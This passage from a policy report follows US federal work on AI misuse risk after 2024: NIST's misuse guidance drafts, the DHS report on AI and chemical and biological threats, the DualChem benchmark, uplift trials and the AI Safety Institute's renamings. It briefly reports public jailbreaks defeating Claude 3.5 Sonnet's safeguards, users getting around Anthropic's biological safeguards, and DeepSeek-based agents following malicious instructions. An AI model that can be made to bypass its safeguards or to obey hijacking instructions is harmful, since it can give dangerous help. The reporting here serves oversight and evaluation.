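The appendices also show that the draft was unfinished. According to notes in both, their section numbers may not match the main text, and both refer to another appendix by its 2024 title. The appendices mostly describe what organizations "can" or "may" do, which is weaker than the main text's language that developers "should" aim to meet the objectives.

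### The public comments

Industry mainly objected that the guidance went beyond what anyone knew how to do. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, recommended that the institute give technical guidance where it existed and label other practices "aspirational". It also argued that the 2024 draft treated all dual-use models alike.

The 2025 draft partly addresses both points. A new footnote acknowledges that the science may not yet allow developers to fully achieve some objectives. The draft also says that small developers may apply the practices differently from large ones, and it lets organizations choose methods they consider proportionate to the risk. The institute did not adopt the label that SIIA wanted, and it even dropped the word "aspirational" from its definition of an objective. The objection has merit, since both drafts describe methods for evaluating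 safeguards as "nascent". But flexibility makes the guidance less useful as a baseline, because the more freely each company can decide what is proportionate, the less an auditor learns from knowing that the company followed it.

Other commenters mostly supported the project but wanted it to cover more. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praised the draft in its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It recommended distinguishing predictable risks from risks that depend on context, covering networks of AI systems in which misuse can spread from one to another, and adding a way to report misuse after release. The 2024 draft already recommended that developers send reports to existing incident databases, but neither it nor the 2025 draft set up its own reporting channel. The 2025 draft also has no separate guidance on networks of AI systems.

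Two groups with different priorities both found something they had wanted in the 2025 draft. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024 and later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. The draft's new emphasis on marginal risk and staged release fits that account, although the Alliance has an interest in presenting its lobbying as successful. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also saw its earlier feedback in the revision, and it welcomed the advice for the rest of the supply chain and the added detail on timelines.

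Organizations continued to comment on the guidance after Trump revoked the order. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) is dated 14 March, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) followed a day later. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil rights and civil liberties nonprofit, also sent comments that month. These organizations evidently thought the guidance was still worth improving almost two months after the revocation, but their letters do not show whether NIST still intended to finish it.

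### Status in December 2026

The latest dated evidence of the guidance's status is NIST's list of current drafts, which was updated on 2 March 2026 and included both versions of AI 800-1. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published a final version, a third draft or a withdrawal notice since that update. The guidance is therefore still formally a draft, and NIST has not said what it plans to do with it.

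The guidance's presence on the list is weak evidence that anyone is still working on it or that NIST plans to complete it. The list contains drafts from as far back as 2019 and keeps old versions after NIST has replaced them, including the 2024 draft of AI 800-1. It also leaves out a draft on AI benchmarks that NIST had published a month earlier.

The 2025 draft passes two of the five tests for a baseline, availability and fixed content, because people can still obtain it under its own version number and permanent link. It has no official standing because NIST never adopted it. NIST has also not published a response to the comments from March 2025.

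### What NIST issued instead

On 30 January 2026, NIST again addressed the testing of AI models in a draft, AI 800-2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, produced it. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft contains preliminary best practices for evaluating language models and AI agents with automated benchmarks, and comments were due by 31 March 2026.

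*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes the three parts of the draft. In the first, evaluators write down what they want to measure and why, choose a benchmark, and record whether it measures that ability directly or only something related to it. The second covers running the test. Whether to allow internet access is an important choice, since a model that can search the web might find the answers. The third covers analysis and reporting. CAISI recommended reporting the uncertainty of a score and not claiming more than the test supports.

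Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 75. If the questions are a random sample of all possible questions, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 61 to 79 percent for the first model and about 67 to 83 percent for the second. The intervals overlap so much that there is little reason to think the second model is better. A developer would need to test many more questions to use this comparison to argue that its new model was no more dangerous than an old one.

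AI 800-2 develops several ideas from AI 800-1, including the difference between a test and the real task, the danger that a model has already seen the answers, and the cost of getting its best performance. But AI 800-2 covers testing in general and lets evaluators choose their own objectives, so a developer could follow it completely and never check whether its model helps people make weapons. Smith reported that, according to the draft, benchmarks work less well for evaluations that involve people, which rules out much of what AI 800-1 covered under uplift.

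On 24 November 2026, NIST released the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the label that federal agencies have had to use for AI since September 2026, so the term does not limit the guidance to AI beyond human ability. The institute, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), asked for comments by 22 February 2027. In AI 800-1, the closest material is the discussion of uplift studies in the chemical and biological appendix.

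NIST may see the new draft as a replacement for AI 800-1, judging by its number, 2400-801. NIST's guide to attacks on machine-learning systems was numbered AI 100-2 in 2025, and its 2026 edition is SP 2400-102, as NIST (2026) announced on 9 November. By the same pattern, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. But NIST has not announced a replacement, and the pattern may be a coincidence. If the new draft does replace AI 800-1, a document about one kind of measurement will have replaced one that also covered planning, release and disclosure.

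NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced IR 8621, a report on a May 2026 meeting with more than 400 participants. The report covers harms from misuse as well as malfunctions and cyberattacks on AI systems. It lists future work, including an update to NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and possible new resources for model developers. The report collects participants' views and is not yet guidance that a developer could follow.

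The next table compares the parts of AI 800-1 with these later documents.

| Part of AI 800-1 (2025 draft) | Closest later NIST document | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat profiles and risk estimates (Objective 1) | None of these | A shared way to describe attackers and estimate added harm |
| Planning safeguards (Objective 2) | None of these | Matching safeguards to capabilities before training |
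| Protecting the weights (Objective 3) | None of these, though NIST's general cybersecurity guidance still applies | Advice on when to halt development |
| Automated tests (Objective 4) | AI 800-2, draft | A focus on dangerous capabilities |
| Uplift studies (Objective 4 and the chemical and biological appendix) | SP 2400-801, draft | A final version |
| Red-teaming of safeguards (Objective 4) | SP 2400-102, draft, for the types of attack | How to set up a red team and judge its results |
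| Release decisions (Objective 5) | None of these | Residual risk, margins of safety, reasons to delay |
| Monitoring and response (Objective 6) | IR 8621, workshop report | Guidance for developers, including legal protection for outside researchers |
| Public reports (Objective 7) | AI 800-2, for benchmark results only | Disclosure of safeguards and of how the company decided |

Most of the work NIST has continued concerns measurement. Companies can find newer federal drafts on how to run a benchmark or study uplift, but the most recent advice on what to do with a worrying result is still the January 2025 draft.

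The administration's policy is one possible reason. Trump's January 2025 order tests whether policies are obstacles to American AI dominance, and advice to delay a release is easier to see as an obstacle than advice on confidence intervals. NIST may also prefer subjects where the science is firmer, as SIIA had urged. That explanation is less convincing for public reports and legal protection for researchers, because a company can publish its methods or promise not to sue without any new science. Both explanations could be true, and NIST has not given a reason.

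## The Homeland Security report on AI and CBRN threats

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) finished its report on AI and CBRN threats in April 2024, nine months before President Trump revoked the order that had called for it. Since then, Congress has broken up the office that wrote the report, and DHS has closed an AI advisory board that the office had hoped to use. DHS does not appear to have published an update. Meanwhile, the AI center at NIST has begun work with a private company on tests of how models handle dangerous chemistry.

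### The assignment

The order gave DHS until 27 April 2024 to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make CBRN weapons. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, DHS had to focus on biological weapons and also consider how AI could help counter CBRN threats. It had to consult the Department of Energy, the White House science office, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. Its report had to assess which types of AI model might pose a CBRN risk, and could recommend regulating those models.

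DHS's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, which worked on preventing and detecting attacks with such weapons, wrote the report. The office finished the 24-page document in late April, but DHS published only a fact sheet at first. The full text came out on 21 June 2024, MeriTalk reported. A month earlier, Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led the office, told FedScoop in an interview (*DHS official*) that the president's advisers recommended making the report public. She also said the office had spoken to many academic organizations and think tanks and to the developers of all the major models.

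The order asked about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones. Callahan said much of the relevant chemistry and biology is on the open internet, where AI developers can collect it as training data, while nuclear research is often on closed or classified networks. The Department of Energy was also still writing a separate, classified report on AI and nuclear threats at the time of the interview.

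### What the office concluded

The office mainly warned about "malign actors' enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). An attacker has to find out what to make, design it, produce it and deliver it. The office expected publicly available AI tools to make information about these steps easier to get. It was less worried about production, because an attacker still needs a laboratory and the skill to use one.

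Callahan said people compared using ChatGPT at the time to having "an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder", and that some expected later models to be more like a graduate student. The help was still mostly limited to work on a computer. In May 2024, she thought the danger that AI would help turn a design into a physical product was perhaps three to five years away (2027 to 2029), and she hoped that making the product would still be hard then.

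Cloud laboratories, which are automated laboratories that customers control over the internet, could weaken this barrier. According to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the office warned that attackers could use them to make weapon components remotely and perhaps anonymously. In principle, a person with no laboratory skills could then get a design from a model and have a cloud laboratory do the physical work.

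The office also considered that a well-meaning scientist using AI could create something dangerous by mistake. It thought gaps in US rules on chemical and biological security made this more likely. NIST's later drafts on misuse don't cover such accidents.

AI companies were part of the problem. They had promised the White House in 2023 to test for such dangers, and Callahan thought they wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how". Each company tested its models in its own way, and not all had access to weapons experts. The office also found that no single US law governed the oversight of AI research and development.

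Some of the uncertainty came from the AI tools themselves. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the office found some chemical and biological models had high failure rates, produced fabricated results or relied on data of doubtful validity. The office expected further development to make them more accurate. That would affect the threat estimate, because tools that often fail waste attackers' time as well as researchers', and more accurate ones would help both.

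The office also saw defensive uses. AI could help investigators trace a chemical or biological agent to its source, monitor whether countries comply with weapons treaties, or spot signs of an attack before it happens. DHS was already using AI to screen passengers and cargo.

### What it did not measure

The report appears to be based on expert judgment and consultation. Neither Callahan's interviews nor the press coverage describes a controlled test of a model, a trial with human participants or a numerical estimate of uplift. The comparison with an undergraduate is an analogy, not a test result. Callahan described attacks with weapons of mass destruction as "low probability, but high impact", but did not say how much AI had changed the probability.

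That limits what outsiders can do with the report. A developer can use it as a checklist of dangers, for instance by asking whether its model could help someone place an order with a cloud laboratory. But the developer cannot compare its test results with the report, which gives no level of performance that the office considered safe or unsafe. Expert consultation was probably the most that a small policy office could manage in 180 days with a technology this new. Measurement was possible, however, since some AI companies were already running their own uplift studies by 2024.

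### The recommendations

The table groups the main recommendations by who would have to act on them, drawing on MeriTalk, Nextgov and FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*.

| Who would act | What the office recommended |
|---|---|
| AI developers | Evaluation and outside red-teaming before a model's release, and reports on hazards afterward; protection of model weights against theft and leaks; detailed practices for releasing code and weights |
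| Owners of scientific data and tools | Credentials for users of high-risk databases; identity checks on customers who want risky design tools; criteria for keeping data on what makes a pathogen or toxin dangerous out of public databases |
| Laboratories | A responsible official to guard the step from digital design to physical production; more oversight of access to remotely controlled laboratories |
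| Federal agencies | Common rules on what to classify; AI risks added to national biodefense plans; weapons training for model testers who pass background checks; test questions with thresholds for unacceptable answers |

The office came closest to proposing a measurable standard in the last item, which called for the government to create sets of questions for language models and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop noted at the time that it was unclear what this would involve. A month later, NIST's first draft guidance on misuse left the choice of thresholds to developers, and the second draft dropped the thresholds.

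The office also proposed a "safe harbor" so that people could report a danger without fear of a lawsuit or prosecution. Without one, a chemist who realizes that an AI-designed compound is far more toxic than intended might keep quiet. Callahan acknowledged in Nover's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* that a promise not to prosecute might need new regulation.

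Otherwise, the office did not ask for new legal powers. Callahan argued that regulation reacts to problems, so by the time it takes effect it is "answering probably yesterday's problem". She preferred to start with existing laws, such as those on export controls, foreign investment and intellectual property, and with the companies' voluntary commitments. If gaps appeared, the department could reconsider.

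This argument has two weaknesses. The office had itself said that limits in existing chemical and biological regulation were part of the danger. And when Callahan listed the laws available to her, she added that it would be "great" to have the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which had set security rules for sites holding dangerous chemicals until Congress let the program expire in 2023. In the argument's favor, a regulation written in 2024 around that year's models would have needed frequent revision. But the choice also meant that no company or laboratory had to follow any of the recommendations, so their adoption depended on officials who would keep pressing for them.

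### The end of the board and the office

In June 2024, a DHS spokesperson told Nextgov that the office would explore how to carry out the recommendations through existing coordination groups and White House initiatives. The spokesperson said it would also include AI in its threat assessments and in its planning and purchasing for state and local governments. There is little public evidence of how far the office got. Some later federal work overlaps with the recommendations, including NIST's drafts on testing models and protecting their weights, but NIST had its own instructions from the 2023 order and would probably have written the drafts anyway. It is unclear whether the report is still on the DHS website.

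The office had mentioned the department's Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board as one of the groups for sharing information and developing good practice. Section 4.3(a)(v) of the 2023 order had required DHS to set up this committee of outside experts to advise on AI in critical infrastructure. On 20 January 2025, before the board legally ceased to exist, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, signed a letter dismissing the members of all DHS advisory committees, including the board's. In the letter, which Reuters saw, he justified the dismissals as a way to stop the "misuse of resources".

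DHS abolished the board itself on 7 March, along with seven other committees. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) relies on Executive Order 14217, a directive of 19 February 2025 on shrinking the federal bureaucracy, and gives as its only reason that closing the committees was in the department's best interest. It does not cite the revocation of the 2023 order or the AI review that followed, so someone who followed only AI policy could easily have missed the closure. The other seven included the department's science and technology advisory committee, where outside experts could also have discussed the report.

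The CWMD Office had better legal protection than the board because the US Code provided for it and for an assistant secretary to lead it. But Congress dismantled the office in the DHS spending law for fiscal year 2026 and moved its work elsewhere in the department. Legis1, summarizing a Congressional Research Service report on the law, called this the one major concession the administration won from a Congress that had rejected several of its other proposals for DHS.

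According to *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026), a post on a chemical security blog, the office's training moved to the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and its equipment for detecting radiation at the border moved to Customs and Border Protection. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' summary of the bill lists $38 million for buying such equipment. A civil servant with the title of coordinator now oversees the department's work on weapons of mass destruction.

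Coyle thought some of these moves made sense, since border officers already operate the radiation detectors and the emergency agency already runs much of the department's training. But he expected the work as a whole to lose influence, because a coordinator carries less weight than an assistant secretary. He called on Congress to rewrite the section of the US Code to match the new arrangement, or at least hold hearings on it.

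Biosurveillance, the early detection of outbreaks and biological attacks, remains a DHS priority. Callahan's office was using AI for it in 2024. According to FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026), the department's Science and Technology Directorate was planning large investments in the field by September 2026, including more test sites and partnerships with industry. But DHS has not publicly given any of the office's successors the separate task of judging whether an AI model could help someone cause an outbreak. The DHS report fails two of the tests for a baseline, because nobody appears to maintain it and the office that could have explained or defended it is gone.

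### The National Academies study

The same part of the 2023 order required a second assessment. Section 4.4(a)(ii) gave the Secretary of Defense 120 days to contract with the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private institution that advises the government on science. The assessment had to cover how AI could increase biological risks, how it could reduce them, and what could go wrong if developers trained models on biological data that the government owned or paid for.

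The study came out after the order was revoked. The National Academies announced it in a news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), last updated on 14 March 2025, 53 days after the revocation. The study's fourth chapter still opens by citing Executive Order 14110, alongside the national security memorandum of October 2024.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) has a narrower and more technical subject than the DHS report. It covers AI-enabled biological tools, which are models trained on data such as protein structures or genetic sequences. Unlike a chatbot, which might explain a laboratory method, a biological tool can propose a new molecule. The National Academies report found that such tools could greatly speed up discovery and design when scientists combine them with ordinary experiments.

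The available data limits what the tools can do. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, works well because its developers could train it on about 200,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out by experiment. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), one of a series of blog posts about the study, reports the study's finding that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

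This matters for biosecurity because an attacker trying to make a virus more dangerous would have to predict how changes to its genes affect disease in a living body, which depends on far more than the shape of one protein. The study's summary figure compares two potential threats that differ in design complexity. According to its caption, current models have limited ability to predict pathogenesis, the process by which an organism causes disease. The figure is reproduced in a 2025 University of Virginia blog post that shares the study's title, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*.

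The study treated new data as an early sign of new abilities and proposed an "if-then" approach to risk. Officials would watch for specific developments and act when one occurred, instead of restricting research on the basis of speculation. For example, if researchers published a large dataset on what makes viruses spread between people, officials would reassess the tools that others could train on it. Unlike a fixed verdict, this approach remains useful after the findings about particular tools are out of date. But it works only if somebody keeps monitoring developments, and the contract covered only a study, not permanent monitoring.

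The study outlasted the order that called for it because the Department of Defense had already arranged the work and the National Academies publish under their own name, so no official had to approve the findings as government policy. Anyone can still download the text, which has a permanent identifier. The University of Virginia post introduced the study in December 2025, and the series was still running in March 2026, more than a year after the revocation. A few blog posts are weak evidence of influence, but they show that the study remained available and useful to some specialists.

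The revocation also mattered less to the study than it might seem, because officials could have ignored the study even if Trump had kept the order. The order named five officials who were to receive the study, including the national security adviser and the Secretary of Defense, but did not require any of them to respond or to adopt its recommendations.

### Testing models at NIST

The most visible public work on CBRN risks from AI models is now at CAISI, the NIST center that wrote the November 2026 draft on measuring uplift. Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, provides for classified testing of advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's main focus as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

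On 28 October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it built with CAISSI. Scale and CAISSI, then called the AI Safety Institute, had signed a research agreement in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the 2023 order. Scale had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

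DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as designing, synthesizing and purifying molecules, and managing information. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), chemistry experts wrote the questions, reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them, and specialists from CAISSI and elsewhere in the government helped decide what to cover. The questions are ambiguous, unlike the openly harmful requests that make up many older benchmarks, which a model can learn to recognize and refuse. For example, a student might ask how to synthesize a harmless material, and someone else might use the same procedure to make a poison.

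Scale tested about 30 leading models. On average they answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 percent correctly. In a separate comparison, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model and about 48 percent with one.

The human comparison is more informative than the model scores because it measures uplift directly. Sehwag told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, but the participants had studied chemistry for years, so the result may not apply to people with no training. The post doesn't give the number of participants or a margin of error. Answering a question about synthesis correctly also doesn't show that someone could carry it out, since they would still have to get the materials and do the work without being poisoned or caught.

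Scale also found that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway. This is not necessarily a mistake, since most people who ask about purifying a compound have good reasons, and a model that refused every ambiguous question would be of little use to chemists. Ideally, a model would refuse when the risk is high and the benefit low, and answer when the reverse is true. Scale looked for this pattern and did not find it. Sehwag said the gap between recognizing a risk and acting on it surprised her most.

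The models' ratings of how serious the risk in each question was also differed from the experts', so a model trained to refuse whenever it rated the risk as high would often refuse the wrong questions. Sehwag concluded that refusals alone may not be enough to manage dual-use requests. The result supports the older DHS recommendation to check who is asking, since a customer's identity can clarify an ambiguous question. A recent case suggests that such checks can be hard to enforce. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that some users had got around its biological safeguards, including controls meant to keep out people from certain regions. The company described the users as "working scientists" and did not assert that they meant harm.

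The 2024 recommendation called for test questions with thresholds. DualChem supplies the questions, but Scale has not announced a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, said that analyzing the results and making policy was the government's job. Scale sells evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in the project, and Fenkell said it could "easily" build more for other fields.

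Scale withholds the test data so that developers cannot train their models on it, which makes the scores more trustworthy. Withholding the data also prevents outside auditors from checking whether the questions are good or running the test independently. DualChem can therefore help the government compare models, but it is less useful as a public baseline.

### What later trials say about barriers

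Two studies with human participants, neither of them part of the order's work, help test the CWMD Office's main claim from 2024, that AI would make dangerous knowledge easier to get while physical production stayed hard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks modeled on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. In the language model group, 5.2 percent completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

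The second study, *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* (2026), covered problems that people can solve on a computer. Novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those without. They also did better than experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that allowed the comparison. Nearly 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

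Together, these results fit the office's view fairly well, but the laboratory trial is weak evidence that the physical barrier remains. If the groups were equal in size, the trial's percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, too few to rule out a moderate effect. The trial also ran from June to August 2025, and a new one could give a different result because the models of December 2026 are far more capable.

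Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, found that many tasks in existing biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about new models' abilities. Recent progress showed up mainly on the hardest tasks, which in theory are also relevant to real-world risk. DualChem can still measure improvement, since the best models score 67 percent, but CAISSI and Scale will need to add harder questions as scores rise.

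## The AI Safety Institute and its two renamings

The NIST body that wrote the misuse guidance and helped build DualChem has had three names since the Department of Commerce announced it in November 2023. It was the AI Safety Institute (AISI) until June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it a new set of tasks along with its second name. Those tasks barely changed with the third name, which followed a presidential order about vocabulary.

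### How Commerce set up the institute

The Department of Commerce announced the institute in the same week that Biden signed Executive Order 14110, in a press release headed "At the Direction of President Biden". A few months later, NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* described the institute's purpose as supporting the work that the order had assigned to the department. The order did not create the institute, however. According to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Commerce set it up under its own longstanding authorities.

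When Trump revoked the order, the institute therefore lost an important reason for its work but stayed in NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation expected the staff to carry on unless Trump told Commerce to change course. It also expected the new administration to scrutinize the institute and at least give it a new name stressing innovation and American leadership. Lutnick announced such a name 134 days after the revocation.

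Americans for Responsible Innovation and ITI, a trade association for technology companies, had led a coalition of more than 45 organizations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, that asked Congress to establish the institute in law. The coalition called the institute "immensely popular," but it was campaigning for the institute and was not a neutral source. Still, its membership suggests that several large developers did not regard the institute as a burden, perhaps because it could neither fine them nor block a release.

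Its first mandate was broad. MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* lists three jobs:

- helping to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models
- developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, for example with watermarks
- providing environments in which researchers could test AI systems for new risks and known harms.

Commerce set out a fuller strategy in May 2024. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates US standards, reported in *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) that the strategy covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* summarizes its three goals as advancing the science of AI safety, demonstrating safe practices and supporting coordination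 between countries. To meet these goals, the AI Safety Institute would test advanced models, write guidelines on assessing and reducing risks, and do technical research.

The AI Safety Institute's strategy was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* also announced plans for a global network of similar institutes. Its members would meet in the San Francisco area, where the American institute had recently opened an office.

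The institute was small for its mandate. Its first budget was $10 million in March 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki and a weak source for a budget figure. If one employee cost $250,000 a year with overheads, that sum would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, chose Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. The institute also drew on outside help. A year after the order, the Department of Commerce counted about 280 members in an AI safety consortium it had created.

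### Agreements and early tests

The institute had no legal power to test developers' models without their consent. In August 2024, it signed separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also covered joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Both agreements were voluntary, and neither depended on the 2023 order.

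Two months later, Biden's national security memorandum made the institute the government's main point of contact with private developers for voluntary testing. In November 2024, the institute brought defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies into a joint task force on testing models for national security risks.

The institute published its first results that same month. Together with the British institute, it had tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The testers examined the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and attacked its safeguards. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, defeated the built-in safeguards that the American team tested.

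The two institutes published a similar test of OpenAI's o1 in December. In the American team's cyber test, o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public challenges, while the best older model tested solved 35 percent. That difference of four challenges is weak evidence of a real gain. The tests were more important as a precedent, because a federal body had examined two American companies' models before release and published its findings, including an unflattering result about safeguards.

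### The change to CAISI

Lutnick announced the first renaming on 3 June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the change as a plan to "reform" the institute, which would stay within NIST. In it, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

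The institute had no power to regulate, so the complaint fits it poorly. The complaint would apply better to the 2023 order's reporting requirement for developers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, another part of Commerce, had proposed that rule.

Lutnick gave the center six tasks. The table compares them with the institute's work and goals in 2023 and 2024.

| Subject | AISI, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | Change |
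|---|---|---|---|
| Testing advanced models | Identify and evaluate new risks of many kinds | Unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons | Kept, but narrower |
| Guidelines | How to assess and reduce risks | How to measure and improve security | Kept, with a new emphasis |
| Developers | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary agreements, and the role of industry's main contact in government | Kept |
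| Other agencies | Joint task force on national security testing | Joint methods and evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Kept |
| Public safety and individual rights | Part of the mission | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authentication and watermarks | Not mentioned | Dropped |
| Test environments for researchers | Part of the first mandate | Not mentioned | Dropped |
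| Foreign AI systems | Not among the three goals | Tests of adversaries' systems for capabilities, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |
| International work | Coordination on AI safety | Resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation, and US dominance of AI standards | Replaced |

Biden made the institute the main contact for industry in the October 2024 memorandum, before Lutnick's changes. Some of the work that the center lost has remained at NIST. By December 2026, NIST was advertising a program in another division, Technology Test and Evaluation, that would give researchers a closed environment for evaluations.

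The word "demonstrable" could matter more than anything else in the list. A tester can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software or gives correct answers about dangerous chemistry, but it is much harder to demonstrate a risk that would appear only in future models or only after millions of people had used a system for years. If officials read the word strictly, they could set such risks aside until some harm had occurred. The statement does not define "demonstrable", and Lutnick's examples are the ones Biden's officials had also focused on.

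People who followed the institute disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion article excerpted by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the new name as a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities", away from reducing long-term risks and answering to the public and toward innovation, speed and international competition. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the center's focus on security flaws and the risks of both American and foreign models. Carson took it as evidence that the administration understood that innovation and security had to go together, and urged lawmakers to give the center enough money and authority.

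Carson's reading is right about the parts of the mandate covering weapons and cyberattacks, where the center kept its job and its access to companies. Carvao's is right about individual rights and the purpose of international work. In June 2025, auditors concerned with biological weapons lost little on paper, but those concerned with discrimination or fake images lost a federal institute that had taken on those subjects.

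### The AI Action Plan's tasks

The administration soon gave the center more to do. On 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which Trump had called for in Executive Order 14179, the January order that also started the review of Biden's AI policies. House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing for a hearing in January 2026, lists what the plan recommends for CAISI:

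- **Dangerous capabilities.** Lead the evaluation of national security risks from the most advanced models, including help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons and new kinds of security flaw.
- **A testing system.** Work with security agencies and research institutions on lasting evaluation programs, and with other science agencies on a national network of evaluators.
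- **Safety research.** Together with two research funders, give priority to understanding how models work, keeping them under human control and making them withstand attacks.
- **Foreign AI.** Help to collect intelligence on other countries' advanced AI projects.
- **Infrastructure.** Help to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and write technical standards for data centers that hold sensitive government work.
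- **Incidents.** Build up the government's ability to respond when AI systems fail or come under attack.

The plan also recommends that the center and several other agencies recruit top AI researchers.

Some of these tasks go beyond Lutnick's statement of seven weeks earlier. The statement names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, and the plan adds radiological and nuclear weapons. The research on human control departs further from the statement, because loss of control is one of the least "demonstrable" AI risks. Neither draft of the institute's misuse guidance had covered it. Loss of control is also a central problem of AI safety, and the administration recommended that the center work on it after removing "safety" from the center's name.

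The plan's recommendations give the center no new legal power or dedicated funding. Officials have acted on at least one of them. NIST cited the plan as the reason for its May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents. In October 2026, the center, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency were among the bodies that jointly advised organizations on preparing for and managing such incidents (NSA, 2026).

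### What the center has published

The work published under each name is better evidence of continuity than a list of tasks. The best-known work from the CAISI period is an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which the center published on 30 September 2025 in response to the Action Plan.

The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks covering both performance and security. The main results were:

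| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How capable were the models? | The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. In software engineering and cyber tasks, it solved over 20 percent more. |
| What did the same performance cost? | On 13 performance benchmarks, one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar results. |
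| Could attackers hijack AI agents? | Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. |
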